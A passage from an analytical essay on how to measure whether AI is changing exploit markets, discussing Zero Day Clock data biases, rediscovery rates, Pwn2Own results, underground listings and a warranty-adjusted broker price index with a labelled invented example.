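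Much of this trend could come from how the site measures time. A flaw disclosed in 2018 has had eight years to be attacked for the first time, while one disclosed in early 2026 had at most about four months before the site's May audit. Only quick attacks could therefore appear in the 2026 figures.

A hypothetical case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attackers always use 20% of exploited flaws by the day of disclosure and start using the other 80% at an even pace over the next 1,000 days. Once all of them have been exploited, the zero-day share is 20% and the median time from disclosure to exploitation is 375 days. But on 11 May, flaws disclosed since 1 January have been public for only 65 days on average, so attackers have used the first 20% plus about 5% more. The zero-day share among flaws exploited so far is then 79% and the median is zero, though attackers' behavior has not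 changed.

The trend is probably at least partly real, because the share also rose steadily between 2018 and 2023, and attackers have had years to exploit flaws from that period. The site could check this by counting, for each year, only attacks that began within 100 days of disclosure.

Some of the site's dates are also unreliable. Jericho (2026), who works on a commercial vulnerability database, points out in a blog post, also called *Zero Day Clock*, that the public catalogues of exploited flaws began only in the early 2020s, so attacks from 2018 may carry dates that are years too late. Disclosure dates are often wrong as well, because a flaw's public identifier can appear long after the flaw is known, which can make an old flaw look like a zero-day. For 2024, the Zero Day Clock site had 320 zero-days, Jericho's database had 89 and Google had 78. The site has also described its measure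 both as the time to a confirmed attack and, on its "About" page, as the time to the first working exploit.

**Rediscovery** affects prices most directly because it determines how long an exploit lasts. Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.76% a year is a pre-AI baseline, but it comes from one group's stockpile. Four people in the industry told DeSombre Bernsen in early 2025 that rediscovery was already becoming more common, because a few companies make most of the world's software. A rise since then would point to AI only if it were faster than that earlier trend.

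The overlap between searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If two independent searches of a program find 40 and 30 flaws, and 6 are on both lists, the program has about 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 flaws that such searches can find. Two teams using the same AI model aren't independent, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Bounty programmes have the data for this calculation, and it would help if they published the share of duplicate reports for each product.

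**Contests** give results within days. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 showed 98 new zero-days and won $1,262,000. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports 73 zero-days and $1,024,750 in prizes a year earlier. The number of flaws rose by 34%, and the average prize per flaw fell by 8% to about $12,900.

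The phone results are the best recent sign that AI may be starting to help with phone exploits. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) announced a record number of phone entries. Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) reports that three of four attacks on Google's Pixel 10 succeeded, as did all seven on Samsung's Galaxy S26.

These attacks may not be the kind that brokers pay millions for. According to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*, the contest's remote category covers web pages and short-range radio connections such as Bluetooth, so an attack may need a click or have to be launched from nearby. The best Pixel attack won $300,000. The reports don't cover how much the phone teams relied on AI, though most contestants at Berlin had used it.

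The number of flaws shown at a hacking contest stops measuring supply once the contest is full. In Berlin, Pwn2Own ran out of slots for the first time in its 19 years. Registration closed early, on 7 May, and some researchers who missed out published their findings in protest, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026). A count of applications, including rejected ones, would be more useful.

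**Underground listings** are the noisiest of these measures. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*, a set of conference slides, counts about 550 exploits advertised in 2023 and 2024, or 26 a month. Exploits for running code remotely cost around $100,000 on average, and those for gaining wider permissions on a machine cost around $60,000. But EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* says those averages come from just over 20 adverts. It also quotes an analyst who found it hard to link peaks in the market's activity, such as 50 posts in May 2024, to specific events. The seller's reputation affects the price, some adverts repeat others, and a police raid can suddenly close a forum.

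| Measure | How soon it shows a change | What can distort it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker price lists | Months to years | Advertising, lists that nobody updates | Everyone |
| Google's zero-day count | Months after the attacks | Better detection, more flaws per chain | Everyone, with a full review once a year |
| Zero Day Clock | Weeks, but recent figures are biased | Short follow-up, wrong dates, changed definitions | Everyone |
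| Rediscovery rates | Weeks, if programmes published them | Several people using the same model, junk reports | Mostly bounty programmes and brokers |
| Contest entries | Days, a few times a year | Limited slots, changes in targets and prizes | Everyone |
| Underground listings | Days | Fake and repeated adverts, forum closures | Security companies, which publish summaries |

Contest entries and rediscovery rates look like the most promising early warnings because they change when researchers find more flaws, without anyone having to revise a price first. However, they reveal little about governments' secret programmes.

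### A better way to use prices

A better price measure would follow one broker over time, so that brokers' arrivals and departures can't move it, and would use the money paid. It would also adjust for the contract. A seller who promises free replacements may hand over several exploits for one payment, as Vitaliy Toropov did. If exploits die at a rate of h a year and the warranty lasts w years, the seller can expect to deliver 1 + hw of them, so:

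price per exploit = amount paid / (1 + hw)

The premium for exclusivity is worth recording separately, partly because inflation doesn't affect the ratio of exclusive to non-exclusive prices. Toropov charged three times as much for an exclusive sale, and the compilation of historical prices lists a 2024 forum advert for a Fortinet exploit with an exclusive sale at twice the price. The ratio should shrink if buyers expect others to find the same flaw soon, because they then have less reason to pay extra.

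The last improvement is to compare prices for targets that AI handles well with prices for targets that it doesn't. A broker's budget, inflation and advertising should affect both groups about equally, so a change in the ratio between their prices is better evidence of an AI effect than a change in either price alone. Published tests have to determine the groups before anyone looks at the prices. Based on evidence from summer 2026, desktop browser chains belong in the first group and zero-click phone chains in the second.

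Even this comparison can mislead. Between 2019 and 2024, Crowdfense's posted price for a desktop Chrome chain stayed the same while its zero-click iPhone price rose by 133%. The Chrome price therefore fell by 57% relative to the iPhone price, and AI caused hardly any of that fall. The measure should subtract this earlier rate of decline, which was about 22% every 18 months.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a result:

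- **For an AI effect:** over 18 months, the browser price falls by at least half relative to the phone price, beyond the old trend, while researchers offer more browser exploits and more of them are duplicates.
- **Against it:** the two prices move together while the number of exploits on offer stays flat, or the browser price falls while researchers offer fewer exploits, which would suggest weaker demand.
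- **Undecided:** both prices fall and researchers offer more of both kinds. AI might be helping with every target, and the comparison can't detect that.

The following figures are invented. They describe one broker's average exclusive purchases before and after an 18-month period.

| Invented example | Browser chain, before | Browser chain, after | Phone chain, before | Phone chain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
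| Posted price | $1.5M | $1.5M | $7M | $7M |
| Average paid | $1.0M | $0.9M | $4.0M | $4.4M |
| Free replacement | None | 1 year | None | None |
| Deaths per year (h) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploits per payment (1 + hw) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Price per exploit | $1.0M | $0.36M | $4.0M | $4.4M |

The posted prices don't change, and the average payment for a browser chain falls by only 10%. Adjusted for the warranty, the price per browser exploit falls by 64%, while the phone price rises by 10%. The ratio of the browser price to the phone price therefore falls by 67% (0.36 / 1.10 = 0.33). The old trend would have lowered this ratio to 0.78 of its starting value, so it ends 58% below the trend (0.33 / 0.78 = 0.42). That passes the test for price, and the result would count in favour of an AI effect if the broker also received more browser exploits and more duplicates.

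The measure needs a lot of sales to be reliable. Suppose comparable exploits typically sell for anywhere from 40% below the average to 65% above it. The real spread may be wider, since Charlie Miller got offers from $10,000 to $80,000 for a single flaw. To tell a halving from chance, the broker would need eight or nine sales in each of the four columns, about 35 in total, while the public record has about six usable sales in a decade.

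Google's bug bounties are the nearest public substitute for broker prices. By October 2026, some Chrome rewards had probably fallen to about 40% of their old level while the top Pixel reward had risen to 150% of its old level, so those Chrome rewards fell about 73% relative to the Pixel reward. But Google can also set bounties low to discourage weak submissions.

A few organisations could track prices much better with records they already have. Zero Day Initiative has bought thousands of flaws since 2005 and prices each one individually, so it could publish a price index by type of product without naming any flaw. DeSombre Bernsen has proposed a government-sponsored broker inside a federally funded research centre to simplify American purchases. That broker would see offers, payments, warranties and duplicates as they happened, so it could notice falling prices months before any price list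 changed, though its customers might not let it tell anyone else.
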